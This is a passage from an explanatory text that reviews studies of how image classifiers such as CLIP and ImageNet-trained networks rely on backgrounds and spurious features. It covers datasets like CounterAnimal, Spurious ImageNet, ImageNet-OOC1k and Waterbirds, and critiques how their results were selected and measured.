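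Wang and colleagues then tested a CLIP model on the photographs. CLIP compares a photograph with the text "A photo of …", completed with each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels in turn, and chooses the label whose text matches best. The researchers kept a species only if CLIP's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each one, they kept only the backgrounds where CLIP was most and least accurate, which left 13,100 photographs of 45 species or groups.

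| Animal | Best background | Accuracy | Worst background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | A person's hand | 17.02% |

These failures occur when the usual surroundings are missing. Wang and colleagues counted how often CLIP was wrong but not which wrong labels it gave, so the figures don't show whether it labelled a polar bear on grass as a sheep or as another kind of bear.

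CounterAnimal includes four kinds of snake. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points lower on grass than on earth for king snakes, and 19.7 points lower for hognose snakes. For garter snakes, accuracy was 48.3 points lower on earth than on grass. Water snakes had the largest drop of the 45 kinds of animal in the dataset, with accuracy 67.7 points lower on the ground than in water.

The water snake result implies that CLIP recognised at least 67.7% of the water snakes photographed in water, since accuracy can't fall below zero. It can have mislabelled at most a third of them, whether as "canoe", "drake" or anything else. Water mostly helped the model identify this kind of snake. CLIP might do worse on a king snake in a lake, but CounterAnimal has no photographs of one.

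The water snake's large drop has several possible causes. CLIP may have learned to associate water snakes with water. The label also contains the word "water", and CLIP matches pictures with text, so a picture without water fits the label less well. On dry ground, the names of other snakes also become more plausible, and choosing one of them would be a much smaller mistake than choosing "canoe". Testing CLIP again with the scientific name, *Nerodia*, in place of "water snake" would help separate the effect of the wording from the other possible causes.

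Another problem with natural photographs is that an animal's pose and visible parts change with its surroundings. Flamingos photographed against the sky are often flying, while vultures in trees are not. Accuracy for sea lions was 40.3 points lower in water than on sand, but a sea lion in water may show little more than its head. Wang and colleagues removed animals that were mostly hidden, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. They also kept only animals that filled most of the picture, which may have made the background matter less than it does when the animal is small.

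### What selection does to the averages

The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to build CounterAnimal lost an average of 30.18 points of accuracy between the best and worst backgrounds. This figure excludes species for which the background made little difference and all backgrounds between the best and worst, so it is not the average effect of surroundings on CLIP.

Choosing the extremes also produces a drop where there is no real effect. Suppose that CLIP recognises a species in 80% of photographs whatever the background (an invented figure). With 146 photographs per background, which is the average group size in CounterAnimal, the measured accuracy still varies by chance:

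standard deviation = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 146) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The best and worst of five such backgrounds would differ by almost 8 points on average, enough to keep the species in the test set. Chance could explain the king snake's drop of 7.8 points, the smallest of the 45, but not the average drop of 30. A simple remedy would be to choose the backgrounds using half the photographs and measure the drop on the other half.

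Wang and colleagues also tested models they had not used in the selection, including other CLIP models and classifiers trained only on ImageNet. In the table below, LAION and DataComp are large collections of captioned images from the web, and ViT-L/14 is a larger version of ViT-B/32.

| Model | Training images | Best backgrounds | Worst backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
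| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every model did worse on the backgrounds that were hardest for the first model, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to that one. But the photographs themselves may explain part of it. If the photographs on grass happened to be blurrier than those on snow, for example, every model would do worse on them. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy, as did those trained on filtered images. Adding more training images of the same quality made little consistent difference.

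The classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly lost less accuracy than the CLIP models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet classifiers are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal specifically. When the researchers built a second test set in the same way, but used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds, CLIP looked more robust. Each test set was harder for the kind of model used to select it, so neither shows which kind relies more on surroundings in general. Testing that would require photographs chosen without using any model.

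The gap also depends on which models one compares. For ViT-B/32, the drop is 30.2 points after CLIP training on LAION-400M and 15.5 after training on ImageNet, but the CLIP version is also worse at recognising animals on the best backgrounds. ResNet-101 and the CLIP model ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B do almost equally well there, and their drops differ by 2.4 points. For ConvNeXt-L and the DataComp model, the difference is 1.7. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for accuracy, though the advantage in these pairs is small. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

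### Scenes without the object

CounterAnimal shows how models perform when an animal is outside its usual surroundings. Photographs of those surroundings without the animal can show whether the scene alone leads a model to label the animal as present. Hendrycks and colleagues had the impression that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested this and many similar associations on real photographs.

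They first had to find out which associations a network had learned. For every training picture of a hummingbird, Neuhaus and colleagues recorded the products of features and weights that add up to the "hummingbird" logit. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding combinations of numbers that vary together. This let them rewrite the logit as

logit = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

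where each α is the contribution of one combination, or component. One component of "hummingbird" turned out to be high for pictures with a feeder. About 15% of the hummingbird training pictures showed a whole feeder, and another 15% showed part of one.

For each label, a researcher looked at ten components. For each one, the researcher saw the five training pictures with the highest α, heatmaps marking the image regions that contributed most, and an artificial picture that a program made by starting from plain grey and adjusting the pixels to raise α. If the artificial picture showed a feeder and no bird, yet the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the feeder alone was probably enough to produce the label.

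Going through all 1,000 labels took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, affecting 233 labels. These features include graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and jets of water for "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of these features. For each feature, they used α to search nine million photographs and selected 75 that contained the feature but not the object. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that the object was absent and at least two of four classifiers had given the photograph the false label.

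Neuhaus and colleagues used the set to test a large ConvNeXt model that was not among the four. It labelled 71% of the handwriting photographs (76% according to a figure caption in the paper) as "quill", although none contained a quill. It also labelled every photograph of ice hockey players in the set as "puck", although none showed a puck. The puck is tiny or out of sight in ImageNet's own pictures, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned what a puck looks like.

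At least two of the four classifiers used to select the photographs gave each one a false label, so those four must have an average false-label rate of at least 50% on the set. Other classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so their rates will be high too. The 71% rate for "quill" therefore applies to the handwriting photographs in this set, not to all handwriting.

Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small check on photographs they had collected without using a model, ten for each of three features. They tested the network in which they had found the features, then repeated the test after removing the spurious components' positive contribution to the logit.

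| Photographs | False label | Original network | Components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeders without a hummingbird | "hummingbird" | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Canals and buildings without a gondola | "gondola" | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| US flags without a flagpole | "flagpole" | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The total number of false labels fell from 21 to 7, which is good evidence that the components helped to cause them. The rates themselves are uncertain, because 6 out of 10 photographs is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The network is also unusually inaccurate, scoring 57% on ImageNet, because its developers trained it to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. Neuhaus and colleagues needed such a network because the artificial pictures would otherwise have looked like noise.

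As with the snake on the lake, the network labelled the gondola photographs as a boat when there was no boat in them. However, the cue may have been the buildings lining the canals rather than the water, since a row of Venetian houses is better evidence for a gondola than open water is.

Part of the problem is also that ImageNet has no label for a bird feeder or a flag, so a classifier that has to choose something might reasonably choose "hummingbird" or "flagpole". But two of the feeder photographs showed bees, and all four classifiers still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is on ImageNet's list. A grasshopper among leaves was similarly labelled "koala". In these cases a correct label was available, but the animal was given the name of another animal common in such surroundings, which is the error imagined for the snake. Both insects are small, so their bodies probably contributed little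 evidence, as in the toy example. Neuhaus and colleagues picked these photographs because all four classifiers had failed on them, and they don't report how often other bees on feeders get the right label.

Training on a longer list of labels helps somewhat. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 labels, includes flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Neuhaus and colleagues compared models using a score called AUC. For "hummingbird", it is the chance that a model gives the label a higher probability on a random test picture of a hummingbird than on a random picture of a feeder without one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One type of network scored 0.850 on average when trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.917 when trained first on ImageNet-21k and then adjusted to the usual 1,000 labels. Scores for some labels, such as "flagpole", were still low after the extra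 training.

AUC can make a model look safer than it is, because it compares a label's probability across images, regardless of which label ranks first in each. Suppose a model gives "quill" a probability of 95% for every real quill and 80% for every page of handwriting. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, yet it would label every page "quill". The large ConvNeXt model came close to this, with an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" and a false-label rate of at least 71%.

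### Wildlife cameras at new sites

People who use classifiers to monitor wildlife often need them to work in places missing from the training data. Neuhaus and colleagues trace the example of the unrecognised cow on a beach to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona. That study is mainly about camera traps, which take a picture automatically when something moves in front of them. Nobody chooses the moment or frames the animal, which removes some of the selection that affects ImageNet and iNaturalist, though someone still decides where to put the camera.

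Beery and colleagues used pictures from twenty camera traps. They trained models on pictures from some of the locations, then tested them on new pictures from both those locations and the rest. The models did very well at familiar locations and poorly at unfamiliar ones. Classifiers had more trouble than detectors, which only had to find the animal.

A camera trap faces the same way all the time, so its pictures have nearly the same background. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a network can learn that a particular fallen log means "coyote". That shortcut would work for new pictures from the same camera but fail everywhere else. But a new location differs in more than its background. The camera may be a different make or hang at another height, so animals appear smaller or at a different angle. Shade changes the colours by day, and at night many camera traps switch to infrared light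 and take grey pictures.

The mix of species changes too, which can lower accuracy even if the classifier ignores the background. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of coyotes and 50% of bobcats at every site (invented figures). Coyotes make up 80% of the animals at the old sites and 20% at the new ones.

| | Coyotes | Bobcats | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sites | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% |
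| New sites | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% |

Overall accuracy drops by 24 points, although the classifier recognises each species just as well as before. Reporting accuracy separately for each species removes this effect. Comparing daytime pictures only with daytime pictures removes much of the effect of lighting, and using the same camera model at the same height at every site removes most of the rest.

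Camera traps offer a simple way to test the effect of the background alone. Wind and moving branches often trigger them, so they take many pictures with no animal. These pictures show the same background as the ones with animals, often in the same light. If a classifier labels empty pictures "coyote" at a site where it was trained on coyotes and "bobcat" at a site where it was trained on bobcats, it has learned to recognise the places. For a fair test, the classifier needs an "empty" label. The empty pictures should also come from cameras in the training set, because a network can't have learned to associate an animal with a background it has never seen.

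## Experiments that change the background or remove the animal

In natural photographs such as CounterAnimal's, an animal's pose often changes along with its surroundings. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing pictures to replace the background or remove the animal.

### Swapping backgrounds between nine classes

In *Noise or Signal*, researchers at MIT used both methods. They grouped 370 ImageNet labels into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and made several versions of each test picture. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 trained on unedited pictures of the nine classes gave the right answer, compared with 11% for random guessing.

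| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Background only | Covered with repeated strips of the background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Same class | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Random class | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Next class | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class on the list | 71.2% |

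The background alone was enough for the right answer in 43.6% of the pictures. The researchers covered the objects with strips of background instead of using an image generator, because a generator trained on many photographs of flowers could give the answer away by filling a hole in a flower with an insect. The size of the covered area still carries some information, since large objects leave large gaps. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black scored about 23% on background-only pictures, so the gaps may account for a small part of the 43.6%.

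Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old scene. Images whose new background comes from the same class have these flaws too, so they make a good control. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points on these images, and by another 14.3 when the background came from a random class. Comparing the random backgrounds directly with the originals would have overstated the effect of a mismatch, at 20.7 points instead of 14.3.

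The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes, but only 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The gap shrank by only 2.3 points when the researchers trained networks on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, although learning finer distinctions might make a network rely more on the animal. Using more training pictures hardly changed the gap either, and the difference between the two groups of networks remains unexplained.

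Another experiment examined which wrong label the network chose, which these accuracy figures don't show. For 87.5% of the cut-out objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class, such as "insect" for a reptile in front of a flower. This is the same type of error as calling the swimming snake a boat. But the 87.5% comes from a search for the most misleading background for each object. Even the most effective insect background produced the answer "insect" for only 52% of the other objects, and most did so much less often.

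The researchers also estimated that one of their networks needed the background to classify 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network got the original right but failed when they pasted the object onto a random background. Pasting itself lowered this network's accuracy from 86% to 74%, even when the new background came from the same class, so the 35% is probably too high.

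Training a network on pictures with random backgrounds made it depend less on the background. It recognised 72% of objects on random backgrounds, compared with 54% for a network trained on the original pictures. But it scored 73% on ordinary pictures, compared with 86% for the other network. Some of that loss may come from training on roughly edited pictures, though some probably comes from ignoring useful evidence in the background.

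### A scale from matching to mismatched scenes

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how recognition changes as an object fits its background less and less. They removed the labelled object from photographs in ImageNet's validation set and used an image generator to fill the hole. A person supervised each edit and rejected pictures with visible remains of the object. This produced 1,137 empty scenes, including 57 of the sea and 52 of rivers. The collection, called ImageNet-OOC1k, also contains 12,321 cut-out objects covering 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

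To measure how far an object is from a background, they compared the labels' weights in a classifier's final layer. The distance between labels i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two labels' lists of weights. The dot stands for multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |uᵢ| is the length of a list treated as an arrow. The distance is 0 if two labels respond to features in exactly the same proportions, and 2 if they respond in opposite ways.

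An invented classifier with only two features shows how this works.

| Label | Weight on ripples | Weight on eyes |
|---|---|---|
| boat | 4 | −3 |
| duck | 4 | 3 |
| snake | −3 | 4 |

Each list has length 5. For "boat" and "duck", the products add up to 16 − 9 = 7, so their distance is 1 − 7/25 = 0.72. The distance is 1 between "duck" and "snake", and 1.96 between "boat" and "snake". A lake with a canoe removed counts as a "canoe" background on this scale. A duck pasted onto it would be a fairly close match, while a snake would be a very distant one.

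Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the labels from nearest to farthest. Their main test used 260 of the backgrounds, ten from each of 26 types of scene, and almost 954,000 composite images. They chose each object's position and size at random, regardless of its distance from the background. On average, the object covered about 10% of the picture, about the same share as the toy snake, which filled 5 of 49 cells.

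They tested 35 models, including older convolutional networks, vision transformers and a CLIP model. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and combines information across them. All the models recognised fewer objects as the distance grew. Accuracy was on average 14.5 percentage points lower in the farthest 25 ranks than in the nearest 25, with drops of 9 to 19 points depending on the model. A straight line fitted to all the ranks drops by only about 9 points for a typical model, so accuracy must change faster near one or both ends of the scale.

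The arithmetic of the final layer is one reason to expect a decline. If an empty lake adds 0.5 to the ripple feature of the invented classifier, the logits for "boat" and "duck" each rise by 2.0, while the logit for "snake" falls by 1.5. The farther an object's label is from the background's label, the less the scene adds to its logit. There would be no such decline if the network's output didn't depend on the background, so the result is good evidence that background features reach the final layer and affect the answer.

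The empty scenes also contain information about the removed object. Six representative models named it in 13.3% of the scenes on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 labels nearest to the removed object's, about nine times as many as expected by chance. Some of the other wrong answers, such as "seashore" for a coast, correctly described the scene. Replacing the background with black, white or random noise lowered the six models' accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, which suggests that they relied mainly, but not entirely, on the object.

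### Checking the scale and the pasted pictures

Accuracy might also fall with distance because the more distant objects happen to be smaller or more roughly cut out. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 such properties, and none correlated with distance by more than 0.027. The most important was the area of the box around the object, which could explain about 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

They also adjusted for the object's size and position and for how difficult each background and each cut-out was in general. This reduced the average decline to 9.9 points, but every model still did worse at greater distances. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, adjusting for unnatural colour and brightness changes along the object's edge made almost no difference. These controls can't rule out problems that occur only in certain combinations. For example, a cut-out lit by strong sun may look normal on a beach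 but strange in a cellar.

The scale could also be circular, because it comes from classifiers like those in the test. Eight of the 35 models helped to define the scale, and their accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average. But accuracy also fell by 13.3 points for the 21 models from unrelated families. Most of the eight lost about as much accuracy when the scale was made from another classifier's weights as when it was made from their own.

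A stronger check used three networks that had learned to represent pictures without labels. The researchers froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise ImageNet's categories. Distances based on these new layers gave an average decline of 12 points. The decline is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the original ten classifiers, though the new layers still learned from the same labels.

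Other definitions of distance gave different results. When the researchers measured distance by the similarity between example pictures, accuracy first fell with distance and then rose slightly above its starting level. Distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline therefore applies to distance based on how classifiers separate labels, not to every combination a person might call unusual.

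The trend also differs between backgrounds. For each of the 260, Bersch and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance and accuracy.

| Correlation | Backgrounds | Effect of greater distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | 129 | Accuracy clearly falls |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 55 | Accuracy falls slightly |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 51 | Accuracy rises slightly |
| Above 0.5 | 25 | Accuracy clearly rises |

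The general trend is reversed for 76 backgrounds. Each correlation comes from only about 20 groups of pictures, so many of the weak ones could be chance. But if distance had no effect, we would expect only three or four backgrounds to have a correlation above 0.5, and 25 did. The backgrounds that reduced accuracy most clearly were mostly natural scenes, while those that went against the trend were more often places such as rooms and roads. The researchers suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about which objects belong there. They have not tested this, and a lake or river may not have the same effect as the average natural scene.

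### When the model finds the animal but gives another answer

A background could mislead a model by hiding the evidence for the object or by outweighing it. To distinguish these possibilities, Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides a picture into 196 patches. The model gathers information from all the patches into a separate set of numbers, which it uses to choose the label.

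For each of 75,000 composites, the researchers worked out what label each patch would get by itself, as Karjauv did with grid cells. They called a case "found-but-lost" if the final answer was wrong but at least 20 patches had exactly the right label. The average object covers about 20 patches.

Found-but-lost cases made up 14.1% of all the composites, or about a third of the errors. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct label was among the network's top five, typically second. In the network's last step, the patches moved closer to the object's label while the summary moved away from it.

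Errors in which fewer than 20 patches had the right label were twice as common and accounted for most of the fall in accuracy as the background became more distant. Losing evidence at the end is therefore a problem in this network, but it explains only a minority of its errors on the composites.

Patches exchange information, so a patch can carry the right label without showing the object. In pictures that the network confidently got right, an average of 142 patches carried the object's label by the end, far more than the object could cover. In found-but-lost cases only about 54 patches did, and in the remaining errors fewer than four.

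Bersch and colleagues used these differences to correct some of the errors. Their rule replaced the network's top answer with the runner-up if three conditions held:

1. The patches favouring the runner-up formed a tighter cluster, as the patches of a single object would. On average, they had to be closer to their centre by more than the width of one patch.
2. The runner-up's logit was less than 1.0 below the winner's.
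3. The two labels were more than 0.5 apart on the distance scale, which runs from 0 to 1 after averaging. This prevented swaps between similar labels, such as two breeds of dog.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors, but it made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 4,249 pictures out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same pictures, so the gain is probably overstated. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. One of them had no separate summary and chose its label by averaging over the patches, yet 14.9% of its answers were found-but-lost, so the separate summary can't be the only place where evidence gets lost.

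The rule would not correct the toy snake's label. In that example, "boat" ranks first, "duck" second and "snake" third, so the rule could at most change "boat" to "duck".

### Adding noise to the animal or the water

Cutting out objects creates unnatural edges. A gentler method is to leave everything in place and add random noise to either the object or its background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including ships, birds, cats and frogs. They measured the difference with a score:

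score = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (2 × the smaller of a and 1 − a)

Here a is the average of the two accuracies. If a model scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, a is 70% and the score is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. The score is positive when the object matters more than the background and negative when it matters less. The division allows a fair comparison with models that lose little accuracy with either kind of noise.

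On average, the object mattered more than the background, but for ships, noise in the background often did more damage than noise on the ship. The researchers report the same for a second class, identified as cats in the paper's text but as birds in a figure caption. They also found ship photographs in which heatmaps highlighted water and coasts. These results suggest that water is an important cue for "ship", as in the example of the snake. But the photographs all contained ships, so the results show how much the label depends on water when a ship is present, not how often water alone would produce it.

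Convolutional networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels depended on the background more than ordinary ones did. Neuhaus and colleagues found their hummingbird feeder example in a network trained this way, so that network may have relied unusually heavily on surroundings. As the noise increased, transformers relied relatively more on the object, while convolutional networks changed little.

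When every pixel gets the same amount of noise, a large background gets more in total than a small object. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal total noise in the two regions and got similar results.

For some labels, the surroundings matter more than the object. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi studied 15 labels for which one network's five most important features were all spurious. The labels include "ski", "seat belt", "snorkel", "hockey puck" and "howler monkey". The researchers removed each object by painting it grey, covering it with a grey rectangle, or covering it with a piece of the background. With each method, a standard transformer still returned the original label for more than half of the pictures, several times its rate for 20 more typical ImageNet labels.

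These objects are often small and close to the edge of the picture. Standard software crops each test picture to a central square before classification, and this sometimes removes the object completely. The classifier then has only the surroundings to use, but the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. Most of the 15 labels are for sports equipment, clothing and similar things, and the howler monkey is the only animal. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that it is on the list because photographers usually find it among dense leaves. Most animals are larger and easier to see than a hockey puck, so the 50% is weak evidence about them.

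### Generating new scenes

Image generators can produce an animal in a new setting without cutting and pasting. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, which also tested the flying robins, compared plain captions such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" with captions that added a setting. It counted how often a ResNet-50 gave one particular wrong label.

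| Animal | Added setting | Wrong label | Plain caption | With the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Green background | "snow leopard" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | On a flower | "bee" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | "chainlink fence" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The flower made the label "bee" about 500 times as frequent, but the error still affected fewer than one fly in a hundred. The ratio is so large partly because the error was so rare to begin with. The crayfish picture also contains a net, so "chainlink fence" is a poor name for a second object that is actually there.

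The flies on flowers may also have looked different from the other flies. Many flies photographed on flowers are hoverflies, which have yellow and black stripes like a bee's. A generator trained on such photographs may draw a stripier fly when the caption mentions a flower. It may also draw the wrong animal. The researchers found that their generator produced the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous captions, and only 0.72% of the flies were labelled "bee", so some of those images could have shown actual bees.

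A very small check on real photographs points in the same direction. The researchers collected 30 pictures for each of four image searches. The number of flies labelled "bee" rose from none to two when the search included a flower, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four when it included a net. If the setting made no difference, a split at least as lopsided would still happen about one time in four for the flies and about one time in 18 for the crayfish.

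Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, found much larger effects by choosing scenes based on the classifier's weights. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. The researchers started each ImageNet label's weights at CLIP's numbers for the label's name, then trained them on ImageNet's pictures. Afterwards, they looked for unrelated phrases that had ended up close to a label, such as "firemen", which was close to "fire truck".

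They then generated 1,000 pictures for each of several captions and recorded both the correct label and the false one that they expected.

| Picture | Correct label | False label |
|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100% | "fire truck": 0% |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | "fire truck": 93.4% |
| A Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | "crossword": 0% |
| The same breed in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | "crossword": 36.6% |

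The peafowl test is the closest of the experiments described here to the error imagined for the snake. The model fails to label a clearly recognisable animal and instead names something that usually appears in such a scene. The drop from 100% to 5.3% would be the same whether the classifier named something absent from the picture or a piece of the firemen's equipment that was really there, so it is important to record the false label too.

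However, ImageNet has no label for firemen or bird feeders, so "fire truck" may be the closest label available for a fireman. The generator could also have put a truck in the background of some pictures, since it too learned from photographs of firemen with fire trucks. Păduraru and colleagues describe the trucks as absent, but any repeat of the test should have people check the pictures. The dog is a weaker example because a newspaper can contain a real crossword. Pictures of gardeners with a peafowl would show how much of the effect comes from adding people of any kind.

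### How people cope with objects in odd places

People also use surroundings to recognize objects. In *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, Davenport and Potter (2004) showed people edited photographs for 80 milliseconds each, followed by a pattern that prevented an afterimage. People named an object more accurately when it suited its setting, and more accurately still when it had no background. The classifiers in ImageNet-OOC1k, by contrast, did worse on isolated objects than on the original photographs, though roughly cut edges may have contributed.

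People find the task hard when they see a picture for only 80 milliseconds, but with a few seconds to look, most would have little trouble recognising a snake on a lake. *Noise or Signal* argues that models rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures without using the background. That seems likely, but the researchers did not test people on their swapped backgrounds.

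*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter et al., 2021) tested people and models on the same scenes, built in a simulated house. Some objects floated in the air, some were the wrong size, and some were in the wrong room. Simulation avoids the rough edges of pasted pictures and allows a direct comparison, but the results for household objects may not apply to animals outdoors. A comparable test for the snake would give people and classifiers the same composite images and the same list of labels.

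### A test for the swimming snake

None of these experiments measures how often a model labels a snake on a lake "boat". Such a test would need ten types of picture: a snake, a duck and a boat, each on water, on grass and on plain ground such as gravel, plus water with nothing on it. The main possible causes of the error should produce different labels for these pictures.

| Cause of the label "boat" | Snake on water | Snake on gravel | Empty water |
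|---|---|---|---|
| The water alone | "boat" | "snake" | "boat" |
| The snake's shape alone | "boat" | "boat" | Not "boat" |
| The shape and the water together | "boat" | "snake" | Not "boat" |

The duck and boat pictures help to explain these results. If the model labels a boat on gravel correctly, it has learned something about boats besides the water around them. If it labels ducks on water "boat" as well, the problem isn't specific to snakes. Labelling a duck on a lawn "snake" would suggest that land favours that label.

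The tester should record the logits as well as the labels. The effect of water on the choice between "boat" and "snake" is

effect of water = (boat logit − snake logit, on water) − (boat logit − snake logit, on gravel)

If gravel favours neither label, the value for the toy snake is (2.6 − 1.5) − (0.2 − 2.0) = 2.9. The tester can calculate the same value for the duck and the boat. If all three values were near 2.9, the water would be adding about the same amount whatever is floating on it. A much larger value for the snake than for the other two would suggest that the effect depends on the combination of a long body and water.

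ImageNet-OOC1k already contains many of the materials, including rivers, seas, fields and a large library of cut-out objects, but it would need some changes. Its software places objects at random, so a snake could end up in the sky. The image generator may also have left part of a wake where it removed a boat, which would make the water look more like the water in photographs of boats. Photographs of lakes without boats would be safer.

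The test should use many snakes and many lakes. Ten snakes on a single lake could only show that something about that lake matters, such as a jetty in the distance. The species should be on the classifier's list of labels but have no special link to water, so a king snake is more suitable than a water snake. The test also needs the usual control, with each snake pasted back into its original place.

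Another drawback of pasting is that a snake cut from a photograph taken on land lies on top of the water, while a swimming snake is partly below the surface. A realistic rubber snake would avoid this problem. The tester could photograph it floating on a pond, then in the same pose on grass and on gravel. The classifier would first have to recognise the rubber snake as a snake on plain ground, or the test couldn't show whether the water caused an error.

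## Experiments that train networks on misleading backgrounds

Edited pictures can show that a trained network relies on the background, but not how it learned to. To study this, researchers build training sets in which they control how often each label appears with each background. They then test the network on the rare combinations.

### Birds on water and on land

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds, which has become a standard test. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The network must label each bird "waterbird" or "landbird". Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear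 on the matching background.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training pictures. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way labelled 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported the accuracy for all four groups.

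| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.5% |

The group sizes come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They assign the sizes to different groups from those given here, but Sagawa and colleagues state that the 56 pictures are the waterbirds on land, and the 95% rule then determines which sizes belong to the other three groups.

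The usual average weights each group's accuracy by the group's size in the training set, which hides most of the problem. Weighted this way, the four accuracies in the table average 98.1%. The average is 91.2% on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score almost 99% on the weighted average.

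Every bird in the dataset is a cut-out, including those on matching backgrounds, so rough edges can't easily explain the differences between groups. But landbirds make up 77% of the training pictures, so a network will tend to label uncertain cases "landbird" whatever the background, which lowers the score for waterbirds on land. Comparing the same kind of bird on both backgrounds measures the background's effect more fairly. In Le and colleagues' results, accuracy on the wrong background was 13 percentage points lower for landbirds and 24 points lower for waterbirds.

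### Scenes with no bird

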